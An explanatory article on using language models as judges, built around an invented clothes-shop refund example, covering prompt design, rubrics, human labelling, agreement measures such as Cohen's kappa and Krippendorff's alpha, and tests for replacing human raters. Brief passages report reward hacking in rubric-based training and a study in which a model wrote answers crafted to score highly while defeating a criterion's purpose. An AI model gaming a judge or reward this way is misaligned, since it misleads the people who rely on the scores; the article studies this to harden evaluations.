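# Language models as judges: custom criteria, worked examples in the prompt, agreement with human raters, and known biases

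## What a language-model judge is and what it is used for

A language-model judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to assess a piece of text, usually one that another model wrote. The prompt contains the text and one or more criteria, each stating a single quality to assess. The judge returns a verdict, which may be a score, a label such as "correct", or a choice between two texts. Researchers and companies use judges to compare models, test products, supply the reward when they train new models, and look for unsafe outputs. Research papers usually call the method "LLM-as-a-judge".

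An invented example shows one reason people build language-model judges. A clothes shop has an automated assistant on its website that answers customers' questions. The shop lets customers return unworn items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund, or for store credit only if the items came from a sale. The assistant writes thousands of replies about refunds every week, each worded differently, and the shop wants to know how many state the policy correctly.

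### Why open-ended answers are hard to grade

The shop could pay people to read the replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls human evaluation the gold standard for measuring what people prefer, but also "exceptionally slow and costly". The time needed depends on the material. Someone who knows the refund policy might need a minute for each reply. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), AI agents were asked to replicate published machine-learning research, and a human expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt. The paper's language-model judge, which ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, graded one for about $66. Judging short texts costs far less. In the price comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per thousand verdicts, each verdict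 covering one criterion for one text.

Before language models were good enough to judge text, the inexpensive alternative was to count words. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, score a text by the words and short word sequences it shares with a reference text. Suppose the shop's reference reads "You can return the jacket within 30 days of delivery for a full refund." A reply that only changes 30 to 60 is wrong, but it shares thirteen of the fourteen words. A correct reply, "Send it back no later than thirty days after it arrives and you get all your money back", shares only two.

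Measurements on real text show the same weakness. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared several automatic scores with human ratings of news summaries, using a correlation that is 1 when two sets of scores put the summaries in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Averaged over four qualities, the correlation with human ratings was 0.17 for ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, and 0.51 for the paper's own judge, which ran on GPT-4. The gap was wider on a question closer to the shop's, whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. On a set of summaries that reword their articles heavily, the correlation was −0.01 for ROUGE-L and 0.54 for the GPT-4 judge. The judge agreed with human raters much better than word counting did, but its agreement was still far from perfect.

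### What goes into a judge and what comes out

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the ordinary judge as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is

*v* = *J*(*x*, *C*)

where *x* is the answer under assessment, *C* is the evaluation context and *v* is the verdict. The context is everything else in the prompt: the description of the task, the criteria, any source material, any examples and any reference answer. In this form the judge has no other evidence about the case. If a reply tells a customer that the refund has already gone through, nothing in *x* or *C* reveals whether it has. You and colleagues review a newer family of judges that can look such things up, for instance by querying a database or running code before they decide.

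For the shop, a minimal prompt could look like this:

```
Below are a shop's refund policy, a customer's question
and a reply to that question.

Does the reply state the refund policy correctly?
Answer "Yes" or "No".

Refund policy: {policy}
Customer's question: {question}
Reply to assess: {reply}
```

A short program fills in the braces for each reply, sends the prompt to the model and counts the answers. This pattern is standard. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a template of almost the same length for judging whether an article supports a sentence, and others for giving a score from 1 to 5 or choosing the better of two summaries.

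This prompt is zero-shot, meaning that it contains no graded examples. A graded example is an answer shown with the score a person gave it. A prompt that includes some is few-shot. For example, the shop could add three old replies with an experienced staff member's verdict on each. One of these replies, about a sale item, could look right at first glance but be wrong.

Both kinds of prompt rely on in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to take up a task from instructions and examples in its input. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, don't change. The same model can therefore grade both refund replies and essays, and a shop that extends its deadline to 45 days can edit one line of the prompt instead of training a model again. (Some developers do train models specially for judging, using verdicts from humans or from a stronger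 model.) But an unchanged model also keeps its prior, the standard of quality or safety it learned in training, and a sentence in the prompt may or may not override that standard.

Without the policy in the prompt above, the judge would have to rely almost entirely on its prior and guess the deadline from what shops generally do. It might well pass a reply that promises 30 days even if this shop allows 14. When a question has a known answer, a reference answer, which is a correct solution included in the prompt for comparison, guards against the same kind of error. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 on ten maths questions, with GPT-4 comparing two answers to each question in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements with the plain prompt, and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. It could solve some of the questions when asked directly, but the wrong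 answers it was shown had misled it. Models have since become far better at maths, so those counts are out of date. But when criteria depend on private facts, such as a shop's refund policy, the prompt still has to include those facts, however capable the model is. Where there is no single right answer, as with the tone of an apology, people usually grade without a reference and rely mainly on the criteria.

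The remaining choice is how many answers to show the judge at once. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives a single answer a score or a label, as in the shop's prompt. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or calls a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a listwise format for three or more. Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off between the first two formats. In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Pointwise scoring avoids that growth, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its absolute scores are likely to shift more when someone replaces the judge model.

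Which kind of judge the shop should use depends on its purpose. A pairwise judge suits a choice between two versions of the assistant. It cannot establish that either version is right, because one reply may be better written than the other even when both give a wrong deadline.

### Origins in 2023

Two papers from the first half of 2023 did much to make the method common. A team at Microsoft released *G-Eval* in March. It gave GPT-4 a task description and a definition of one quality, such as coherence, and had the model fill in a rating on a form. This didn't require human-written reference summaries, which are expensive to collect for each new task.

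In June, Zheng and colleagues published the paper that gave the method its name. People strongly preferred chatbots tuned to follow instructions over the untuned models, even though the two scored almost the same on standard multiple-choice benchmarks. To measure this preference, they built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. They then tested whether GPT-4 could replace the human voters, and reported that it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure became the usual justification for using language models as judges, although it describes one model from 2023 and general preferences between chatbots.

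*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences. Language-model judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation, at 43%. About 95% of the papers still report some automatic metric, and BLEU, which counts matching words, appears in four out of five papers on machine translation.

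### Where judges are at work in 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks are the most visible use of language-model judges. PaperBench is a good example because its task would be impractical to grade by hand at scale. For each of twenty research papers, Starace and colleagues worked with the paper's original authors to write a rubric, which is a set of criteria with a description of what earns each score and sometimes with weights. Together, the rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. The judge grades each requirement separately, and the final score is a weighted average of the results. Before relying on the judge, the team compared its grades with those of human experts and found an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines the rates of false passes and missed passes into one number, with 1 as perfect).

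In product testing, judges mostly supplement human evaluation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed or pilot AI agents between July and October 2025 and found that 74% of the systems relied primarily on human checking, with judges as an additional layer. In the interviews in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), product teams wanted automated evaluation but for now relied on their own impressions, user feedback and experts. One interviewee found a judge most useful for pointing out where a reply was strong or weak, and cared less about its numerical scores.

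The closest published parallel to the shop is *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), which covers two and a half years of judging whether business agents completed their customers' tasks. For one agent, the judge alone matched independently reviewed human labels in 75.6% of cases, a human reviewer alone in 67.9%, and the two working together in 82.1%. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the order of the three could partly be due to chance. A single human reviewer was wrong about a third of the time, which matters when a judge is evaluated by its agreement with humans.

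A judge's mistakes have the most far-reaching effects when it is used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that earned more. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and set the reward. No such program exists for medical advice or customer service, so developers have a judge apply a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual calculation. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a desirable feature and negative for an undesirable one, and the judge decides whether the answer has that feature. The reward is the sum of the absolute weights of the desirable features present and the undesirable features absent, divided by the sum of all the absolute weights.

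Suppose the shop gives a weight of 3 to stating the deadline correctly, 1 to mentioning the rule for sale items, and −2 to promising something the policy does not offer. A reply that states the deadline correctly, omits the rule for sale items and makes no false promise scores (3 + 0 + 2) / 6, or about 0.83.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question. In their best version, the judge received the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench than a model whose judge had rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a newer variant that scores each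 answer with several judges and uses the spread between their scores as part of the training signal.

Developers also use language-model judges to evaluate safety, for example to count how many replies in a set of thousands gave real help with dangerous requests. Li and colleagues describe two common kinds of safety judge, a general model with a written content policy in its prompt and a smaller model fine-tuned on safety data. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, observe that researchers in evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety arrived largely independently at the same design, in which people spell out the criteria and a model applies them.

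### What makes a judge useful

Whether any of these judges is worth using depends on how closely it agrees with the right human raters and which irrelevant features affect its scores.

The shop's judge should agree with the staff who handle refunds and know about the sale-item exception. Customers might well prefer a warm reply with a generous but false deadline. A high raw agreement rate can also mislead. If 95 of every 100 replies are correct, a judge that answers "Yes" to everything agrees with the staff 95% of the time but misses every incorrect reply. Yang and colleagues found that only 16% of the 2025 papers in their collection explicitly checked a judge against human evaluation.

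The second question needs its own tests, because a judge can agree with people on most items and still err in the same direction on the rest. Zheng and colleagues listed the order of the answers, their length and their authorship among the things that might affect a verdict. Random mistakes largely cancel out over a thousand replies, but a consistent bias does not. If the shop tries a new version of its assistant that writes longer replies, and its judge gives longer replies higher scores, the new version will look more accurate even if it states the policy correctly no more often.

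## Collecting human ratings and measuring agreement with them

Before anyone at the shop writes the judge's prompt, the refund staff should label a sample of replies by hand. Most of these labels will later form the validation set, which is kept out of the prompt and used only to test the judge. Labelling first also shows where the criteria are unclear. For example, if one staff member passes a reply that says "You have 30 days to return it" and another fails it for not mentioning that the 30 days start at delivery, the word "correctly" in the criteria is too vague for a judge to apply reliably. In *Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, experts agree on a rubric, label 30 to 50 samples and write a reason for each label before anyone configures the judge.

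### Who should rate, and how many people

The right raters depend on the criterion. The shop's customers can judge whether a reply is clear or friendly, but the refund staff should check whether it follows the policy.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much lay raters can miss. GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts by people in distress, and one criterion was whether an answer endorsed the writer's own view of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Two clinically trained raters both found such endorsement in 30 instances. The majority of about three lay raters found it in only 18 of those (60%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%), although their questionnaire asked about it directly. The lay raters also rated answers in the style of a friend and of a therapist about equally helpful, even though the friend-style answers contained more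 endorsement. Thirty instances is a small sample, but a judge tuned to these lay labels would have been trained to miss much of the endorsement that the clinicians found.

Using a single rater costs less, but the judge picks up that person's habits and mistakes. In the study of business agents described earlier, a lone human reviewer was wrong about a third of the time. Two raters can reveal disagreements but can't settle them, while three always produce a majority on a pass-or-fail label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror also recommend at least three raters in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), because a comparison with two only shows which of them the judge resembles more.

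Chrome for Developers suggests ways to reduce the labelling work. A second expert can label a small part of the first expert's sample, and if the two disagree, they fix the rubric before labelling more. An expert who works alone can relabel a random tenth of the sample a week later without seeing the old labels. The guide also allows a model to propose labels for experts to correct. This saves time, but the proposed labels may influence the experts, which would make the judge look better than it is.

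Published advice on sample size ranges from 30 to about 100 items. For the shop, the number of wrong replies in the sample matters more than the total. If 5% of replies are wrong, a random sample of 100 contains about five wrong ones, far too few to measure how often the judge detects them. The staff can add replies they suspect are wrong, as Chi and colleagues oversampled answers with a rare behaviour. But they can't then use that sample to estimate how common wrong replies are overall.

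### Disagreements, ties and contested replies

Raters can resolve some disagreements by talking, such as when one of them overlooked a sentence or the rubric needs another line to cover the case. A majority vote usually settles the rest, but the resulting label doesn't show whether the vote was three to zero or two to one.

Raters still disagree about other replies because more than one label is reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of forcing raters to choose one label anyway. A person and a model may both treat "Yes" and "No" as defensible but choose differently, so their forced labels disagree even though they interpreted the item in the same way. Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters mark every label that could reasonably apply. This changed the choice of judge for rating whether online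 comments were toxic. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on forced labels, but when measured against the fuller ratings, it was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small, which had ranked second from last on forced labels. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced labels led to judges that performed up to 31% worse than the ones their method selected.

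Contested replies should stay in the validation set, because similar replies will come up when the judge is in use. The shop can add a third label, "Could be either", and explain when to use it. It can then decide whether such replies count as failures. Someone who uses the judge to block bad replies would probably count them, while someone who compares two versions of the assistant might not.

In pairwise comparison, a person who must choose between two equally good replies picks one more or less arbitrarily, and a judge that picks the other is marked wrong. Ties also occur when a judge scores answers one at a time and gives two of them the same score. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), such ties are so common that agreement looks much higher when they count as correct. An agreement figure therefore needs a note on how ties were counted.

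### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the shop has labels for 100 replies, and the judge has graded the same 100.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Staff fail | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of replies to which the staff and the judge gave the same label, which is (76 + 8) / 100, or 84%. Much of this agreement would arise by chance. The staff pass 80% of replies and the judge passes 88%, so if their labels were independent, both would pass 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% of replies and both would fail 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%. Chance agreement is the sum, 72.8%.

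Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the two raters achieve:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the shop, κ = (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. A judge that passes every reply agrees with the staff 80% of the time, but its chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is 0.

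Chrome for Developers asks for a kappa of at least 0.61 between the experts before anyone tests a judge. That threshold is a convention, and kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose the shop's judge still passes 95% of good replies and rejects 40% of bad ones, but only 5% of the replies are bad. Its agreement rate rises from 84% to 92%, while its kappa falls from 0.41 to 0.30. Kappas from samples with different failure rates are therefore hard to compare.

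The most useful number in the table for the shop is the judge's recall for bad replies, which is the share of them it caught. It caught 8 of 20, or 40%, but with so few bad replies this figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 61%. The judge's precision, the share of its "fail" verdicts that were right, is 8 of 12, or 67%. The judge passed 12 bad replies and failed only 4 good ones, so its pass rate is 88% when the staff's is 80%. The shop can correct this gap with figures from the same table, as a later section explains.

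The same pattern appeared with a stronger judge in *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI agents leak confidential information when they write messages for office workers. For each confidential item, a GPT-5.2 judge decided whether the agent's message had used it. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human raters 88% of the time. But 38 of its 43 errors were leaks that the human raters had noticed and the judge had missed, an imbalance that can't be seen from the agreement rate alone. Fu and colleagues therefore treat their leakage rates as a lower bound.

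### Measures for scores on a scale

If the shop scores replies from 1 to 5 instead, plain kappa treats a 4 in place of a 5 as just as wrong as a 1. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size, most often the squared difference. Being one point off then costs 1, and being four points off costs 16. The formula is

κ_w = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average penalty observed and *D*ₑ the average penalty expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated.

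Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ, but it calculates the expected disagreement from all raters' scores pooled together. It works with any number of raters, with labels or ordered scores, and with missing ratings, so it suits a team where whoever is free rates the next batch. Fleiss' kappa also handles three or more raters, for unordered labels.

Correlations measure whether judge scores rise and fall with human scores. For human scores *x* and judge scores *y*, with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, Pearson's correlation is

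*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

and it reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, so it only depends on the order of the scores. Kendall's compares all pairs of items. It is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. With coarse scales many pairs tie, and a common variant called tau-b adjusts for that.

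None of the three correlations changes if the judge adds a point to every score. For example, if the staff give four replies the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, all three correlations are 1, even though the judge and the staff disagree on every score.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, squared penalties | 0.71 |
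| Krippendorff's alpha, squared penalties | 0.71 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation | 1.00 |
| Average judge score minus average human score | +1 |

Whether this judge is good enough depends on how the shop uses it. It ranks the replies perfectly, but if the shop sends out every reply that the judge scores 4 or more, it will send the reply that the staff gave a 3.

A judge can also give scores close to the human ones and still correlate weakly with them. In SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, human experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for factual consistency. Calderon and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, a small model, also gave mostly 5s, so it stayed closer to the experts on this quality than larger models, which gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Yet over the whole collection, its correlation with human scores was 0.12. *Beyond correlation* (2024) warns that a single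 overall correlation can hide important discrepancies in a judge's labels. It is safer to report the correlation together with the agreement rate and the average difference.

### Human agreement as the comparison figure

Human raters also disagree with each other, and how much depends on the task. Calderon and colleagues calculated how often pairs of human raters agreed in several datasets. Experts comparing chatbot conversations in MT-Bench agreed 66% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.49). Crowd workers agreed 86% of the time (kappa 0.74) when labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but only 33% of the time (kappa 0.26) when choosing among 16 kinds of relationship between two words. A judge with 66% agreement would be at the human level on the MT-Bench comparisons but well below it on the restaurant reviews. Before the shop sets a target for the judge, it should calculate how often its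 own staff agree on the same replies, using the same measure.

This comparison can make the judge look better than it is. People usually compare the judge with a majority vote or an average of several raters, but compare the raters with each other in pairs. A combined rating contains less random error than any single one, so it is easier to match. Suppose three staff members each label a reply correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of replies (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and their majority is right about 90% of the time. A fourth person who is also right 80% of the time will agree with that majority on 74% of replies, and so will appear to beat the human level by six points despite being no more accurate than the others.

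Averaged scores have the same effect. In general, if any two raters correlate at *r*, another equally good rater correlates with the average of *k* of them at

*r* · √[*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)]

For *r* = 0.50 this gives 0.58 with the average of two raters and 0.67 with the average of nine.

In a study by Chi and colleagues, two clinical raters had a weighted kappa of only 0.40 with each other on endorsement, while the judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the average of the two. Chi and colleagues warn that averaging can produce such a gap and that it doesn't show the judges to be better raters. The same caution applies to the results from Fu and colleagues. Their judge matched the majority 88% of the time, compared with 84% to 86% agreement between pairs of people, but it matched individual raters between 83% and 91% of the time. For a fair comparison, the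 shop can leave out one staff member at a time and measure how well that person and the judge each match the rest.

### Repeatability is a separate property

If run twice, a judge may give the same reply different verdicts. Much of this variation depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that, at a temperature of 0.7, at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score for that reply. Chrome for Developers recommends setting the temperature to 0 and checking that repeated runs give identical verdicts.

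A judge that gives the same score every time can still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times with the same rubric. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their Pearson correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA, the more consistent judge, also scored the answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 points for Qwen. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with the human scores, so agreement between two judges is also weak evidence that they are right.

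These models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and the answers they judged came from a version of GPT-2, which is much weaker still. The nine people also agreed unusually closely, correlating with each other at 0.967, compared with 0.41 to 0.77 in the datasets with numerical scores that Calderon and colleagues studied. The correlations are therefore a poor guide to how a current judge would perform. With any model, though, running the judge twice measures its random variation, and only human labels can reveal an error that it makes every time.

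### Single answers and rankings of systems

All the measures so far concern individual replies. If the shop only wants to know which version of its assistant is better, it needs the judge to rank the versions correctly. A judge can be good at judging individual replies and bad at ranking versions, or the reverse.

Suppose the staff would pass 800 of 1,000 replies from version A and 840 of 1,000 from version B. One judge agrees with them on everything except 80 wrong replies from version A, which it passes because they sound confident. Its agreement rate is 96%, but it passes 880 replies from A and 840 from B, so it ranks the worse version higher. A second judge gets one label in five wrong at random, so it agrees with the staff only 80% of the time. On average, though, it passes 680 replies from A and 704 from B, which is the right order.

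*JuStRank* (2025) therefore tests judges on rankings directly. It combines a judge's scores into one score for each system and compares the resulting order with a human ranking. It argues that tests on single answers overlook a judge's bias for or against particular systems. The size of the gap between systems also matters. In the example above, random errors shrank the gap between the versions from 40 replies to 24, so the shop would need more replies to detect it. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual tests of judges differ from how judges are used in model development, and tests them on pairs of systems that are closer in capability. A judge that can tell a strong assistant from a weak one may not help a developer choose between two successive versions of the same assistant.

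### A formal rule for replacing human raters

An agreement rate or kappa alone is not enough to decide whether a judge can replace human raters. Calderon and colleagues proposed a statistical rule for this decision, called the alternative annotator test. The test leaves out one rater at a time. It requires at least two human raters, preferably three or more, and in most cases 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out rater *j*. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as rater *j*. (For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining raters' scores instead.)
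2. Let ρ*ʲ*(judge) be the proportion of items on which the judge matches the remaining raters at least as well as rater *j* does, and ρ*ʲ*(human) the proportion on which rater *j* matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ*ʲ*(judge) > ρ*ʲ*(human) − ε with a one-sided paired t-test. The margin ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. If the judge wins against at least half of the raters, it may replace them.

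The suggested margin is 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, on the reasoning that a larger loss is acceptable when raters are more expensive. The result depends heavily on this choice. Nearly every judge that Calderon and colleagues examined passed the test on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05. Anyone using the test should fix the margin before seeing the results.

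Rare failures cause a more serious problem, because a judge that passes every reply, including the wrong ones, can still pass the test. For example, 5 of 100 replies might be wrong. Three staff members all fail those 5, and each also mistakenly fails 3 correct replies, never the same ones. When the first staff member is left out, that person agrees with the other two better than the judge does on the 5 wrong replies, the judge agrees with them better on 3 correct ones, and the other 92 are ties, which count for both. So ρ(judge) is 0.95 and ρ(human) is 0.97. The difference of 0.02 is well within the margin of 0.2, and the same holds for the other two staff members. Calderon and colleagues describe an adjustment that gives more weight to items with rare labels, and the shop would need it.

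In the paper's own experiments with six models from 2024, at least one judge passed on nine of ten datasets. No judge passed on MT-Bench, the source of the often-quoted figure of more than 80% agreement with people.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), a successor to the original test, removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after over many random resamples. The judge passes if the replacement raises the disagreement, 1 − α, by no more than about 10%. Because alpha corrects for chance, this version handles the shop's rare failures much better. In the example above, the judge that passes every item would lower alpha from about 0.59 to 0.28 and clearly fail the test.

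Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. One dataset had known correct answers, so they could also check the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

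Both tests measure the judge against what the human raters have in common. When the raters barely agree, replacing one of them with random ratings hardly lowers the agreement. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below an alpha of 0.1. They advise running the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A shop whose staff agree less than that should revisit its criteria before running the test.

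## Writing the criteria and choosing the form of the verdict

Once the refund staff have labelled a sample of replies, the shop can replace its short prompt with one that states what the judge must check. The version below covers one criterion, the return deadline.

```
ROLE
You check whether replies from a clothes shop's assistant
follow the shop's refund policy.

TASK
Assess the reply on the criterion below and on nothing else.

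CRITERION
The reply states the correct deadline for returning the item.

VERDICTS
Yes: The reply says that the customer has 30 days from
delivery, or gives the date on which those 30 days end.
No: The reply gives no deadline, a different number of days,
a different starting point or no starting point.
Cannot assess: The reply gives a date, but the order record
has no delivery date to check it against.

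REFERENCE MATERIAL
Refund policy: {policy}
Order record: {order}
Customer's question: {question}

REPLY TO ASSESS
{reply}

OUTPUT
Explain your verdict in one or two sentences and quote the
words it depends on. Then write Yes, No or Cannot assess
on a separate line.
```

The role line only identifies the kind of work. It contains no facts, so a grander role such as "You are an expert in consumer law" would not help the judge learn this shop's deadline.

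The task part restricts the judge to one criterion. When a judge assesses several qualities at once, its view of one can affect its view of the others. For example, it may judge the facts in a friendly reply more leniently. To reduce this effect, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for building judges, sends each criterion to the model in a separate call.

The reference material now includes the order record, because the judge needs the delivery date to check a reply that says "You have until 8 April".

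The descriptions of the verdicts set the boundaries between them, and their wording matters most at the top of a scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that judges and human raters interpreted absolute phrases such as "Entirely accurate" differently. One judge seldom chose that level although the raters often did. Another chose it for 70 of 117 answers, while the human labels put only 50 of 120 there. The study did not test whether other wording would remove the disagreement, but a description such as "No statement contradicts the policy" at least gives the judge and the raters the same thing to check.

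The output format lets a program find the verdict, and the quoted words let a staff member check it in a few seconds.

### Making a criterion checkable

The shop's original question was "Does the reply state the refund policy correctly?" In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) warn about wording like this with an example from a similar shop. A judge with the rubric "helpful, factual, and clear" may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30 days. They check whether each criterion measures one behaviour, contains no contradictions, can be answered from the material in the prompt, describes concretely what earns a high or low score, and makes clear which cases it applies to.

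The original question measures several behaviours at once because the policy contains a deadline, a starting point, a condition (the item must be unworn) and an exception for sale items. "Correctly" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that everything in the reply is true or that the reply leaves out nothing important.

Suppose a customer ordered a jacket on 1 March, received it on 9 March, and writes on 3 April to ask whether it is too late to return it. The assistant replies, "You have 30 days to return the jacket for a full refund." Nothing in the reply is false, so a judge with the original question could reasonably answer "Yes". But a customer who counts from the order date will conclude that the deadline passed on 31 March, when the 30 days run from delivery and end on 8 April. Under the new criterion the verdict is "No", because the assistant didn't say when the 30 days start.

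The new wording settles the disagreement in the earlier example, where only one of two staff members passed such a reply. The shop could instead have chosen to accept replies without a starting point. The staff have to make that policy decision and then relabel any replies they had judged by a different standard.

Precise wording can also create loopholes. A reply that says "The deadline is 30 days from delivery, but don't worry, we take things back at any time" contains the right deadline and could pass. To find such loopholes, Roy and colleagues had one model write answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. A separate model, which saw neither the strategy nor the score, checked whether the high-scoring answers were genuine. In tests that mainly used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. After revisions to the wording, 36.0% did, and agreement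 between judges barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.519). The revisions included limits on when a criterion applies, caps on the score, and statements of what not to reward. The shop could add "Answer No if another sentence in the reply contradicts the deadline."

### One overall verdict or several criteria

A rubric can produce a single overall judgement (holistic), a separate score for each quality (analytic), or a list of yes/no checks. Chen and colleagues call the last kind atomic because each check establishes only whether something is true, not to what degree.

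*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared these forms on reports about security problems in simulated cloud systems. The test set had 24 correct reports and 48 with one planted flaw each, such as a missed problem or an invented one. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a single verdict without a rubric, it passed every correct report. It also passed every report that missed a problem, because the prompt did not require completeness. With six hand-written yes/no checks, all of which a report had to pass, the same judge passed 96% of the correct reports and caught every flaw. It caught 52% of the flaws with only two of the checks and 74% with four.

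Most of this improvement came from what the checks covered. When Asgari and colleagues put the same six checks into one paragraph and had the judge give one overall verdict, it passed 98% of the correct reports and still caught every flaw.

Adding checks can make a judge reject more good responses. On RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries in which human annotators had marked unsupported statements, Sonnet 5.5 without a rubric passed 81% of the faithful responses and caught 88% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general checks, it caught 95% of the unfaithful responses but passed only 41% of the faithful ones. One check, which forbade any conclusion beyond what the source directly supports, failed about half of the faithful answers to questions by itself. Answering a question from several passages usually requires a small inference, which the annotators had accepted. Writing the same ten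 checks as one paragraph with one verdict raised the pass rate for faithful responses to 75%, because a single borderline inference no longer failed the whole answer.

If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good replies, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of good replies pass all ten, even though no single check looks faulty. The shop should therefore add a criterion only if a reply that violates it is unacceptable.

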